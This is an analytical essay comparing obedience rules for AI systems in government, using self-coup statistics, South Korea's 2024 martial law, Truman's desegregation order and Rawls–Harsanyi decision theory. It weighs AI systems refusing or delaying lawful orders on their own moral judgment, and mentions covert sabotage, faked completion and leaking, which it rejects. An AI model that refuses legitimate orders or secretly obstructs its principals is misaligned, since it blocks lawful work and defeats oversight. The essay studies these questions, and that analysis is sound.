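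A system that uses moral judgment can refuse an order that is lawful but terrible, which is a clear advantage. The difficulty is deciding whose morality it should apply. O'Keefe and colleagues recall that in early 2024 Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. They also cite studies which found that the political views expressed by AI models were closest to the centre left. They argue that laws passed by elected legislatures are a more legitimate source of limits than the values of a company's staff.

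Critics make a similar complaint about Anthropic's constitution. *The Enlightened Absolutists* points out that the company writes, interprets and enforces it, and "can rewrite it tomorrow". An essay in Lawfare argues that Anthropic overstates the constitution's legitimacy, and notes that Rozenshtein reads it more as a "character bible" than as a legal charter. Publishing the constitution at least lets outsiders argue with it. But people who don't know which party they will belong to have little reason to give a company's moral views a veto over elected governments, since the company might change those views after the next election.

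### The five orders under each rule

The table shows what each rule calls for, which may differ from what a trained model actually does.

| Order | Obey the officeholder | Obey the executive's lawyers | Independent legal reading | Short refusal list | Open moral judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a programme, as promised and within statute | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys | Probably obeys, but might refuse if the cuts seem cruel |
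| Dismiss protected officials on a contested theory | Obeys | Obeys | Depends on the expected ruling and the threshold | Obeys | Hard to predict |
| Withhold money the legislature voted | Obeys | Obeys | Depends on the expected ruling, if a court would ever give one | Obeys | May depend on what the money was for |
| Audit opponents' donors | Obeys | Refuses unless the lawyers approve | Refuses | Refuses if the list covers political targeting | Refuses |
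| Stop certification of a lost election | Obeys | Refuses unless the lawyers approve | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The order to stop certification gives a strong reason to reject total obedience. The order to end a programme gives some reason to worry about open moral judgment, because a system might block a lawful policy that people voted for. The audit order mostly tests whether the system can detect the order's purpose. A system that would refuse to target donors may still process their names if they arrive as a plain list of taxpayers, with no mention of donations.

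Following the executive's lawyers, an independent reading or a short list would lead to much the same result for these three orders, provided that the lawyers are honest and the list is well written. The results differ more for the dismissal and spending orders, because everyone can agree on the facts and still disagree about the law. A legitimate reformer might dismiss protected officials because they are obstructing a programme, while a would-be autocrat might dismiss them because they investigate corruption.

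Suppose a law-following system estimates a 60 percent chance that the courts will uphold the dismissals. If it obeys whenever an order is more likely legal than not, it sends the dismissal letters. If it must be 90 percent sure that the order is legal, it refuses, and the officials keep their jobs for now. The threshold, which somebody chose in advance, therefore determines which side gets its way for the months or years before a court rules.

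The other rules also favour one side while the dispute is unresolved. The executive's lawyers will usually favour the officeholder. A short list also favours the officeholder unless it covers dismissals, but adding "dismissing anyone whom a statute protects" would build one side's constitutional theory into the rule. Under open moral judgment, the result depends largely on the values the developer trained into the model.

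The spending order is harder still. A dismissed official can sue to get the job back, but the people who would have benefited from the withheld money may have no right to sue, so a system that predicts court rulings may have no ruling to predict. If the authority to spend expires at the end of the budget year, a long enough delay cancels the programme. But if the system refuses the order, it goes on paying, and the government may not be able to get the money back if the officeholder turns out to be right about the law.

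### Responses short of refusal

A state AI has choices besides obeying and refusing, and they are most useful when an order's legality is in doubt. It could ask for written authority before sending the dismissal letters, so that a named person has to state the legal basis and take responsibility for it. It could wait ten days to give the officials time to ask a judge to intervene. For the spending order, it could notify the legislature on the day the payments stop.

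Forethought proposes several measures of this kind, mainly for military systems and AI developers. When a request has both proper and improper uses, the system could carry it out but log it, and reviewers could later compare it with the requester's official duties. Large groups of autonomous weapons could need approval from several people before acting, and from more people for bigger changes to their goals. A court might also be able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought also wants systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup.

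These measures have drawbacks. A ten-day wait matters little for one set of dismissals, but a reformer who faces the same wait on every order may run out of time before the next election. Opponents can also use each delay to organise. Logs protect nobody if only the officeholder's own staff can read them, or if those staff can delete them. Sending a question to court is difficult too, because American federal courts decide disputes between parties and do not give general legal advice. Somebody would have to sue, so the system or the agency would first have to tell the people affected.

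None of the five rules allows active resistance. A system that refuses an order may not pretend to have carried it out, sabotage the work, lock officials out of their accounts or leak documents on its own initiative. Alerting a legislature does not count as active resistance if the law set up that channel in advance and the officeholder knows about it. Human caseworkers sometimes resist by quietly working slowly, but engineers should not build this behavior into a system, because outsiders could not easily tell a system that secretly obstructs a bad leader from one that is secretly loyal to somebody else.

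Open refusal also leaves the officeholder free to give the job to a human official, who can still object or resign. But this works only if the agency still employs someone who knows how to do the job.

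## How often each error happens and what it costs

A state AI that waits ten days before carrying out a suspicious order may stop a coup, or it may delay a policy that voters chose. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how often elected leaders try to escape constitutional limits, how often subordinates stop them by refusing, how often refusals block a leader acting within the law, and how much harm each outcome does. Political scientists have counted the leaders' attempts with some care, but nobody has done the same for refusals that block lawful action, and most estimates of the harm are guesses.

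### How often elected leaders try

The clearest attempts are self-coups, in which a sitting leader acts illegally against a court, a legislature or an election to gain or keep power. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who compile a dataset of coups, reported in Asia Times that democratically elected leaders had attempted 46 self-coups since 1945, a third of them in the past decade. Over half targeted courts or legislatures, and about 40 percent targeted elections or their winners. Only a quarter involved an emergency declaration.

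Their definition is narrow. When Bolivia's courts let Evo Morales run again in 2017 despite a term limit, Chin and Wright did not count it, because the procedure was constitutional. Other researchers draw the line elsewhere. Arthur Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, listed 147 self-coups by leaders of all kinds between 1950 and 2022, and another 90 events that met only part of his definition. (He is not the law professor Jack Goldsmith.)

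Many leaders weaken democracy gradually, without anything as visible as a self-coup. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, tracks this by asking thousands of experts to rate countries. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) records an episode of "autocratization" when small yearly falls on a scale from 0 to 1 add up to more than 0.1. It counts 44 countries in such an episode at the end of 2025. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those had since become autocracies.

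Of the 28 democracies on the list of countries still in decline, 15 have collapsed, or 54 percent. This is not the chance that a declining democracy will collapse, because the list leaves out countries that recovered and countries that settled into dictatorship. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies had also joined the list only in the past two years.

Calculating a rate per term requires a count of terms. V-Dem counted 95 democracies in 2016 and 87 in 2025, so a decade contains roughly 900 years of democratic government, or 225 four-year terms. The count for established democracies includes only those V-Dem calls "liberal democracies", where courts and legislatures also constrain the executive. Their number fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025. If the fall was steady, they had about 600 years of government between 2010 and 2025, or 150 terms.

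| Event | Count | Four-year terms | Rough rate per term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-coup attempt in any democracy, past decade | About 15 | About 225 | 7 percent |
| Start of a substantial decline in a liberal democracy, 2010–2025 | At least 8 | About 150 | At least 5 percent |
| Such a decline ending in autocracy by 2025 | At least 2 (Hungary and Serbia) | About 150 | At least 1 percent |

The counts come from the researchers, but dividing them gives only a rough estimate. Chin and Wright may not define a democracy exactly as V-Dem does. They also say self-coups typically don't happen in long-established democracies, so 7 percent is probably too high for those countries. The count of eight declines is too low because it omits any that had ended by 2025.

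A leader also doesn't always cause a decline. Nord and colleagues report that some scholars blame the legislature for Peru's. A failed attempt may barely affect the scores. Nord and colleagues date the end of South Korea's last decline to 2023, a year before its president sent soldiers into parliament.

Scholars also disagree about expert ratings. Andrew Little and Anne Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), looked at more objective signs, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic. The eight declines include the United States under Donald Trump, where supporters of a strong presidency would describe much of what V-Dem recorded as reform. The rate therefore also depends on which leaders count as would-be autocrats, which is disputed.

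Over ten terms, a rate of 1 percent gives about a 10 percent chance of at least one such leader, and a rate of 7 percent gives just over half.

### How often refusal stops them

According to Chin and Wright, more than four in five self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders succeed, compared with only half of ordinary coups. At most nine of the 46 self-coup attempts therefore failed. Most failures happened when military and party elites defected, which suggests that defections helped stop between a tenth and a fifth of all the attempts.

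Even that range is weak evidence that refusal causes attempts to fail. Officers may abandon a leader because the attempt is already failing, which would make their refusal partly a result of the failure. Party elites are often legislators, whom the leader does not command. The data may also understate the effect of refusal, because a leader who expects the army to refuse may never try, and a dataset of attempts omits such cases.

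Chin and Wright count Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 election as an attempt. In January 2021 he considered making Jeffrey Clark acting attorney general. Clark wanted to send Georgia officials a letter casting doubt on the state's result. Senior Justice Department officials told Trump they would resign if he appointed Clark, and he dropped the idea. State officials, judges and Vice President Mike Pence had to block his other efforts, and none of them worked under the president's orders as a department lawyer does.

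### South Korea, December 2024

At 10.29 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, citing a threat from "pro-North Korean anti-state forces". The opposition controlled the National Assembly and had blocked much of his programme. Few people had expected martial law, and most had dismissed an opposition lawmaker's warning of it that August as partisan talk, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* notes that the country had seen four peaceful changes of government since 1987.

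Police sealed off the Assembly and special forces entered the building. Other troops occupied the election commission. Koo reports in *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection* that prosecutors accused Yoon of ordering the arrest of the Assembly's speaker and the leaders of both main parties, including his own.

The Assembly can demand that a president lift martial law, but its members had to reach the chamber to vote. By 1.02 a.m., 153 minutes after the declaration, 190 of the 300 members had assembled and voted unanimously to end martial law, according to Links' *South Korea*. Eighteen of them belonged to Yoon's party. Yoon lifted martial law a few hours later.

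Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that his commander told him to bring lawmakers out of the building. He said he replied that his unit could not do this, and that he told the troops following him to wait on the far side of a bridge. Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the intelligence service, testified that he declined to help track down politicians on an arrest list. Yoon disputed much of this testimony. Many other soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025) links their reluctance to the memory of May 1980, when soldiers killed pro-democracy protesters in the city of Gwangju.

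Many people obeyed. The police chiefs sent officers to seal the gates, and the special forces broke in. Yoon also had to hold a cabinet meeting before declaring martial law, but he treated this as a formality. The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal* reports that he summoned enough ministers for a quorum and started once they arrived, while seven others never heard about the meeting.

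**What else stopped Yoon's attempt.** Parliamentary staff fought the soldiers inside the building. *South Korea shook a presidential power grab* (Lee and Yang, 2024) describes crowds outside confronting soldiers who were reluctant to attack them. Some people stood in front of armoured vehicles. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* argues that without these citizens the army might have arrested the lawmakers before they could vote. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, gives the soldiers less credit. It argues that loyalists ran key commands and that the attempt failed only when the opposition and civil society resisted quickly. Chin and Wright add that Yoon acted without first securing the support of his own party's leaders, which is very unusual.

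These accounts are consistent if the soldiers' reluctance and the crowd's resistance both gave lawmakers time to vote. Neither alone would have ended martial law. South Korea's Constitutional Court, which unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025, credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

Much of the help came from soldiers who neither refused openly nor did what their commanders wanted. A state AI that must either obey or refuse openly cannot copy them, so an open refusal or a fixed delay would have to serve the same purpose. A delay of two and a half hours was enough that night, but a fully obedient system controlling the building's doors could have locked the lawmakers out within seconds.

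A month later, in early January 2025, Yoon's security service obeyed him and blocked the investigators who came to arrest him. *Appeals court sentences Yoon to seven years* (Song, 2026) reports that the Seoul High Court said he had treated the guards as if they were private forces. When the investigators tried again later that month, most of the guards stood aside.

On 19 February 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. South Korean presidents can lawfully declare martial law, but the judges held that using it to paralyse the legislature can be insurrection even if the declaration looks constitutional. They treated the decision to send soldiers to the Assembly as the core of the crime, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026). Yoon's former defence minister received 30 years and the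 former national police chief 12. The court acquitted two other officials for lack of evidence.

A separate ruling in April dealt with obedience more directly. Yoon had told a press secretary to draft guidance defending martial law to foreign reporters with false claims. The trial court had acquitted him on this charge, reasoning that presidential secretaries have to do their jobs even when an instruction rests on false information. The High Court disagreed, saying that officials must act lawfully and in the public interest and need not follow unlawful or unjust instructions, The Korea Herald reported.

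Judges have also punished ministers who went along with martial law. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reports that in October an appeals court upheld the conviction of South Korea's former justice minister but reduced his 25-year sentence. The court reasoned that someone with his career must have known that martial law was unconstitutional. The former prime minister received 15 years.

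A dangerous order can also be hard to recognise when it arrives. Prosecutors said that around October 2024 Yoon had sent drones over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). A short refusal list that covered arresting lawmakers would not have covered a drone flight, which would have looked like an ordinary secret military operation.

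### Countries where one leader controlled the executive

In South Korea, refusal helped on one night. The legal scholar David Driesen studied what happens over years when officials lose the independence to refuse. His *The Unitary Executive Theory in Comparative Context* (2020) compares Hungary, Poland and Turkey, where ruling parties took political control of prosecutors, media regulators, election authorities and other state bodies, and could then use them against opponents or to protect allies. Driesen concluded that American courts should be wary of giving a president unlimited power to dismiss officials, because that power makes the same strategy easier.

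The comparison is good evidence of how centralised control can lead to autocracy, but not of how often it does, because Driesen chose countries where democracy had already declined. A fair test would also include countries with centralised executives that stayed democratic. The three ruling parties also had other advantages, such as large parliamentary majorities or sympathetic courts, so control of officials was probably one cause among several.

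Hungary and Poland also diverged. Nord and colleagues class Hungary as an electoral autocracy from 2018, meaning it still held multiparty elections but no longer met their minimum standard for fairness and freedom. Poland's ruling party lost power after the 2023 election, and they now count Poland among the countries recovering from a decline.

### How often officials block a legitimate leader

On 26 July 1948, President Harry Truman signed Executive Order 9981, which called for equal treatment and opportunity in the armed services regardless of race. As commander in chief, Truman had the power to do this. But the order did not mention segregation, and it allowed time to make the changes without harming efficiency or morale.

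The Army used that leeway to delay desegregation. Its chief of staff, Omar Bradley, said within days that the Army was not out to make social reforms and would keep separate units until the country changed. Kenneth Royall, the Army secretary, defended segregation as efficient. The Army also limited Black soldiers to about 10 percent of its troops until 1950. Truman had appointed a committee under Charles Fahy, a former solicitor general, to oversee the change, and it spent months arguing with Army officials over job assignments and the quota.

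Heavy losses in Korea did more to change the Army than the order had. Commanders there needed replacements for white units, so they began assigning available Black soldiers to them. The Army did not dissolve its last all-Black units until 1954, more than a year after Truman left office. The Air Force, whose leaders had already planned to integrate, had mostly done so by 1950. Morris MacGregor tells this history in *Integration of the Armed Forces, 1940–1965* (1981), published by the Army's historians.

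The lawful order took six years to carry out, and the delay harmed soldiers in segregated units. An obedient personnel system could have assigned recruits without regard to race almost at once. A system instructed to refuse orders that threatened "efficiency or morale" might have sided with the generals, and could have quoted the president's own words in support.

Trump's first term produced a much longer list of complaints. James Sherk, who worked on civil service policy in the Trump White House, collected them in *Tales from the Swamp* (2022) for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He described career staff who withheld information, delayed regulations, produced unusable drafts and refused assignments. In one of his examples, Justice Department lawyers would not work on a case accusing Yale of discriminating against Asian American applicants.

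Sherk had a stake in the argument, because his list supports Schedule F, a plan he helped design to remove job protections from many officials who work on policy. The list also relies heavily on the accounts of political appointees, and the officials they accused might describe the same events as legal advice or ordinary delay. Critics of Schedule F, including the public administration scholar Donald Moynihan, dispute that sabotage was widespread. These are reasons to give the list less weight, but they do not show that every incident in it was invented.

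Some officials have described their own resistance. James Jeffrey, Trump's envoy for Syria, told *Defense One* in November 2020 that his team had been "always playing shell games" to hide from its leaders how many American troops remained there, though Trump had wanted most of them out. A president has the authority to decide where to station troops, even when many people think the decision is a mistake, and he can't exercise it if officials hide the number from him. People who admire Colonel Cho and Jeffrey equally might feel differently about Jeffrey if they had voted for the withdrawal.

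*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), a more systematic study by Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, matched American federal personnel files with voter registrations and followed the same procurement officers through changes of president. Contracts had larger cost overruns and longer delays when the officer's party was out of power, a milder problem than sabotage. The researchers thought lower morale was the likely cause. A state AI might avoid this disadvantage of having human officials with political commitments, but the study did not measure how often officials refuse orders.

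No one has measured how often officials wrongfully refuse or delay lawful orders. Doing so would require a sample of lawful orders, including the thousands that officials carried out without complaint, and a neutral judgment of which delays were wrongful. Memoirs and newspapers record dramatic refusals, but a regulation that officials quietly delay for a year may leave no trace.

### What each outcome costs

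If Yoon had succeeded, South Korea would probably have gone through a period of dictatorship, according to an admittedly speculative article in The Political Quarterly. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 percent in the long run. If losing democracy has the opposite effect, which is an assumption, the economic damage alone would be very large. The figure also omits prison, censorship and deaths.

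Some acts of wrongful obedience do less harm than that. An official may help an autocrat take a single step that a court later reverses, or help with an attempt that would have succeeded anyway. The expected harm from obeying one order is therefore the harm of a breakdown multiplied by how much obeying raises the chance of one, and nobody can measure this for an individual order.

No comparable estimate exists for wrongful refusal. It might delay a contract or keep an army segregated for six more years, and people who disagree about the policy will disagree about whether the delay did any harm. Whatever the policy was, a chooser behind the veil can at least count the harm to voters whose lawful choice had no effect. Wrongful refusal may also be far more common than wrongful obedience, so the great harm done by each coup isn't enough to show that wrongful obedience is worse overall.

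### Which error is harder to undo

Many people would accept frequent wrongful refusals because they believe autocracy is permanent. An autocrat can take over the courts, the press and the election authorities, which people would need to reverse the mistake. Nord and colleagues consider the democratic declines of Russia and Türkiye finished because both countries settled into stable autocracies. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral study, found that leaders who extend their rule illegally tend to stay in power longer than leaders installed by coups. Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, dismissed parliament in July 2021 and was still in office more than three years later.

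But many declines in democracy are later reversed. In 2025, Nord and colleagues counted ten countries where democracy was improving after a recent decline. Five of them had avoided a breakdown and three had quickly restored democracy after one. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), by several of the same researchers, found that 52 percent of all declines since 1900 were reversed, as were 73 percent of those in the past 30 years. About nine in ten of these reversals restored democracy to at least its earlier level.

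Even so, recovery can be slow and incomplete. Poland's new government struggled to undo its predecessor's changes to the courts, partly because presidents from the other side could veto its laws. Zambia is still listed as recovering, although it has already begun to slip back. Autocracy is often reversible, but people may lose years to it, and they cannot know in advance whether their country will recover.

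Obstruction is usually easier to correct. Truman could appoint a committee and replace an Army secretary, and the Air Force's progress undermined the Army's claim that integration was impractical. But this correction depended on having several services with different leaders. If every branch had used one personnel system with the same rule, they might all have refused, with no faster branch to prove them wrong. A state AI could make wrongful refusal last much longer than human officials can, especially if voters and legislators have no practical way to change its rule.

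Repeated obstruction can also damage elections. People who vote for change several times without getting it may decide to support a leader who promises to ignore the rules. Yoon defended martial law partly by complaining that the opposition had paralysed his government with impeachments and budget cuts. The court said these grievances motivated him but did not justify his actions. The opposition was using the legislature's own powers, so this was not wrongful refusal, but it shows how a would-be autocrat can use obstruction as an excuse to break the rules.

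Wrongful obedience is therefore worse than wrongful refusal when an order helps to disable the courts or elections that could correct the mistake. For most other orders the difference is much smaller, and it may disappear if the same refusal rule applies across government and no elected official can amend it. This favours strict limits on a few kinds of order over a general readiness to refuse.

### Which figures are measured

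| Quantity | Available figure | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per term that an elected leader seriously tries to escape constitutional limits | Roughly 5 to 7 percent, and perhaps lower in old democracies | Researchers counted the events, but the definitions are disputed and the division is approximate |
| Share of self-coup attempts that failed with help from defections | Roughly 10 to 20 percent | Based on at most nine failures, with uncertain causes |
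| Share of lawful orders that officials wrongly block | None | Case histories and partisan testimony only |
| Cost of losing democracy | Perhaps a sixth of income per person, plus harms nobody has priced | An estimate for gaining democracy, applied in reverse |
| Cost of one wrongful refusal | None | A guess that depends on the policy |
| Chance that an AI system's refusal stops an attempt | None | No government has faced this case |

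The figure missing for AI is the one most needed for setting an obedience rule, and human experience could lead us to underestimate or overestimate how much an AI's refusal would obstruct an order. A system that refuses in every office at once would be a bigger obstacle than one colonel at a bridge. But the soldiers who hesitated in Seoul could see the crowd and remember Gwangju, and an officeholder whose software refuses an order may tell a technician to switch it off.

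## Comparing the rules with numbers

Nobody knows how often an AI system's refusal would stop a would-be autocrat, or how many lawful orders the same system would block. Someone choosing between the rules can still calculate how much worse autocracy would have to be than a blocked reform for refusal to do more good than harm. The same calculation helps identify which of the unknown figures matter most.

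### The break-even condition

The comparison covers a single four-year term. Let *p* be the chance that the officeholder is a would-be autocrat, and *b* the chance that such a leader succeeds if the state AI obeys every order. A rule requiring the AI to refuse some orders lowers that second chance by *s*. If an autocrat would succeed 80 percent of the time with a fully obedient AI and 60 percent of the time with one that follows the rule, *s* is 0.2. Under a legitimate leader, the same rule leads to an average of *f* wrongful refusals per term. *A* is the harm from autocracy and *R* is the harm from one blocked reform, measured in the same unit.

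Under full obedience, the expected loss per term is *p* × *b* × *A*. Under the refusing rule it is:

*p* × (*b* − *s*) × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R*

Subtracting this from the loss under full obedience leaves the net gain from refusal:

Net gain = *p* × *s* × *A* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R*

The *b* has cancelled out, so the chooser does not need to know how often an obedient system would let an autocrat succeed. The rule beats full obedience when *p* × *s* × *A* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R*. Put another way, autocracy has to cost more than this break-even value:

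*A* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R* / (*p* × *s*)

The condition leaves out the harm caused when a system refuses a would-be autocrat's ordinary lawful orders, such as orders to pay pensions. It also assumes that the rule doesn't affect how many would-be autocrats reach office, which critics of strict constitutional limits would reject.

### An illustrative example

The values of *s* and *f* below are invented, because no government has measured either for an AI system. Let *p* be 5 percent, near the rough rates for elected leaders. Let *R* be 1, so that *A* is the number of blocked reforms that together would be as bad as one autocracy.

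| Rule | *s* | *f* | Break-even *A* | Net gain per term if *A* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal list | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4.75 | 0.45 |
| Law-following AI | 0.3 | 0.5 | About 32 | 0.28 |
| Open moral judgment | 0.35 | 2 | About 109 | −1.03 |

The example assumes that a short list wrongly blocks one lawful order every twenty terms, law-following AI one every two terms, and a system using its own moral judgment two every term. It also assumes that the broader rules add only a little protection, because the short list already names the most dangerous acts. The example omits the rule of obeying the executive's lawyers because its *s* depends almost entirely on whether the officeholder can find a compliant lawyer.

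For the short list at *A* = 50, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.2 × 50, or 0.5, and the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. Full obedience scores zero by definition, so the short list and law-following AI both do better than full obedience, and open moral judgment does worse.

Law-following AI passes its own break-even test here but still isn't the best choice. Compared with the short list, it adds 0.1 in protection and 0.45 in wrongful refusals. With those differences, the break-even formula shows that law-following AI beats the short list only when *A* is above 85.5. Open moral judgment beats law-following AI only when *A* is above 570.

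Whether 50 is a sensible value for *A* depends on what the system blocks. Suppose autocracy lowered national income by a sixth for ten years, and a blocked reform would have raised it by 1 percent for three years. *A* would then be about 56. If the reform would have raised income by only 0.1 percent, *A* would be about 556, and law-following AI would be the best of the three rules. Counting the people autocracy imprisons and kills would raise *A* further, while counting the harm to voters whose lawful choice had no effect would lower it, because that harm is part of *R*.

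Extending the example to ten terms does not change the break-even values. The chance of at least one would-be autocrat rises to about 40 percent, but there are also ten times as many chances to block a legitimate leader. A longer period strengthens the case for refusal only if an autocracy outlasts the term in which it began, because *A* then has to include the harm in all the later terms.

### Choosing without probabilities

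All these results rely on expected value, which is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability. Decision theorists have proposed other methods for people who don't trust their probabilities. One is maximin, which compares only the options' worst cases. Another is minimax regret, which measures how much worse each option does than the best option for the same situation, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

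In the next table, *A* is again 50. A would-be autocrat with a fully obedient system succeeds 80 percent of the time, close to the rate Chin and Wright found for self-coups.

| Rule | Expected loss under a would-be autocrat | Expected loss under a legitimate leader | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full obedience | 40 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Short refusal list | 30 | 0.05 | 7.5 |
| Law-following AI | 25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
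| Open moral judgment | 22.5 | 2 | 2 |

Every rule does worst when a would-be autocrat is in office. Open moral judgment does best in that case, so maximin favours it. Minimax regret also favours open moral judgment, whose largest regret is the 2 units it loses under a legitimate leader, where full obedience would lose nothing. Full obedience has by far the largest regret, because under an autocrat it loses 17.5 units more than open moral judgment does.

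The same facts therefore support the short list or open moral judgment, depending on the decision method. The regret result is close, and law-following AI would have the smallest maximum regret if *A* were a little under 40. Maximin also depends on how the chooser describes the cases. The table compares expected losses under each kind of leader, but a stricter version of maximin would compare final outcomes. An autocrat might succeed under any of the four rules, so the worst final outcome is always a loss of at least 50, and that version would give almost no guidance.

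Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses *p*, so a chooser following either rule would pick open moral judgment at *A* = 50 even if only one leader in a million were a would-be autocrat.

### Which method fits a veil of ignorance

Harsanyi (1975) thought maximin was disqualified because its choices do not depend on how likely the outcomes are. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, he imagined a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job at home, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires catching a plane, which might crash. Someone who follows maximin has to take the New York job, however safe the flight and however much better the Chicago job, and by the same reasoning should never cross a street.

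Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever you choose, you act as if that result were at least as likely as the other. He argued that following maximin behind the veil amounts to being nearly certain that you will be the worst-off person, and he saw no justification for that belief.

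His argument can be used to check the example. At *A* = 50, open moral judgment has the highest expected value only if *p* is above 37.5 percent. A chooser who picks it acts as if more than a third of elected leaders were would-be autocrats, which is several times the rates that researchers have found. A chooser who doesn't use maximin can make the same mistake by seeing two kinds of leader and giving each a 50 percent chance.

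According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls thought maximin was rational in the original position because the choice there is so serious and nobody can ever revise it. He did not recommend it for everyday decisions. He listed three conditions that make maximin reasonable: people have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, the maximin option guarantees a result they can live with, and every alternative could lead to one they could not accept. He later said that the first condition played only a minor role and that the other two were what mattered.

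Those conditions fit Rawls's principles of justice much better than they fit an obedience rule. His principles guarantee everyone's basic liberties, but no obedience rule can guarantee that an autocrat will fail. In the example, an autocrat has a 45 percent chance of success even under open moral judgment. The chooser also has some evidence about *p*. And a legislature can revise an obedience rule that works badly, though a rule built into many systems may be hard to change.

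This objection doesn't apply to Rawls's concern for the worst-off person. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguished the maximin rule for uncertain choices from a similarly named principle of fairness, and defended the principle without using the rule. A chooser can therefore use realistic odds and still give extra weight to the people an autocrat would jail or deport. This extra weight increases *A* in the formula. If it raises *A* from 50 to 100, law-following AI becomes the best rule.

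Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two sides express different ideals and that neither simply made a technical error. On this reading, Rawls left out probabilities to express ideals of autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi assumed equal chances to express an ideal of impersonality, so better data would not settle the disagreement. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* also leaves the dispute unresolved. It finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but treats the utilitarian sum as only one of many things that morality might require people to maximise.

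The two sides disagree less in practice when the choice is about an obedience rule. Even the delegates to Rawls's constitutional convention would have no reason to ignore how often leaders turn against the constitution. Expected value is the better starting point, as long as the chooser also considers who bears the losses.

### The case against constitutional precautions

Constitution-writers had a version of this dispute long before anyone used the word "maximin". Adrian Vermeule's *Precautionary Constitutionalism* sets out the cautious position, that institutions should be designed to prevent serious abuses of power even when the abuses are unlikely or nobody can estimate their probability. It compares constitutional limits to the rule that a company must prove a drug safe before selling it. David Hume advised constitution-makers to assume that every officeholder was a knave. An opponent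 of the American Constitution who wrote as Brutus went further, arguing that people should never authorise their rulers to do anything that could injure them.

Brennan and Buchanan make the most persuasive argument for Hume's advice. If a bad officeholder does much more harm than a good one does good, designers should give bad officeholders more weight than their numbers alone would justify. The break-even formula already does this, because a large *A* can outweigh a small *p*. Brutus's principle is different because it does not depend on *p*.

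In a companion chapter, *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule argues that constitution-makers should weigh the risks of acting against the risks of not acting, and take only the precautions that this comparison justifies. He thinks the best amount of abuse is above zero, because every useful power can be misused. He traces this approach to the founders' dispute over standing armies.

Opponents of the Constitution wanted to ban armies in peacetime, because a despot could use one against the people. Alexander Hamilton replied that a country without an army would invite invasion. He argued that if the states rejected the union, they would arm against each other and their governments would drift towards monarchy. The ban would then have produced the despotism it was meant to prevent. He also did not expect a ban to hold, because Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had already had to raise troops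 against uprisings. Joseph Story, a later commentator, preferred to grant the power to raise an army and then check its misuse.

Each of these objections applies to a state AI that refuses orders, but they affect different parts of the formula.

Hamilton's point about invasion is that a precaution can sacrifice other things people need, and *f* × *R* already includes those losses. His doubt that a ban would hold concerns *s*, which is close to zero if a president can replace a refusing system within an hour. In that case the public has accepted the wrongful refusals for almost no benefit. Story's preference for checking misuse would favour an obedient system whose victims can go to court. This works for a cancelled permit that a judge can restore, but not for an order to ignore the judge, and it works badly when the system finishes before anyone can sue.

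The most serious objection is that refusals might produce more autocrats. Vermeule describes a country whose elaborate checks block every reform until the public welcomes a dictator to remove the checks. Suppose that a short refusal list angered voters and raised *p* by *d*. An autocrat in the example still succeeds 60 percent of the time with the short list, so the increase would add *d* × 0.6 × *A* in expected harm. The list prevents 0.05 × 0.2 × *A* in expected harm. The two are equal when *d* is about 1.7 percentage points.

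*A* appears on both sides of that comparison and cancels out. Defending the list by insisting that autocracy would be catastrophic doesn't answer the objection, because a worse catastrophe makes the backlash worse too. Vermeule says maximin is "at odds with itself" in such cases, because the precaution may itself cause the worst case.

The evidence for a backlash is weak. Vermeule cites Latin American countries where deadlock between presidents and legislatures seemed to end in dictatorship, but he acknowledges that researchers dispute the connection. Less stable countries may simply be more likely to choose presidential systems. The political science newsletter Democracy and Autocracy (2021) described a review by Hicken, Baltz and Vasselai in which fewer than 30 percent of studies found a direct link between presidential government and democratic breakdown. Their own analysis found no systematic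 evidence of such a link. These studies concern whole constitutions, so they provide only indirect evidence about software.

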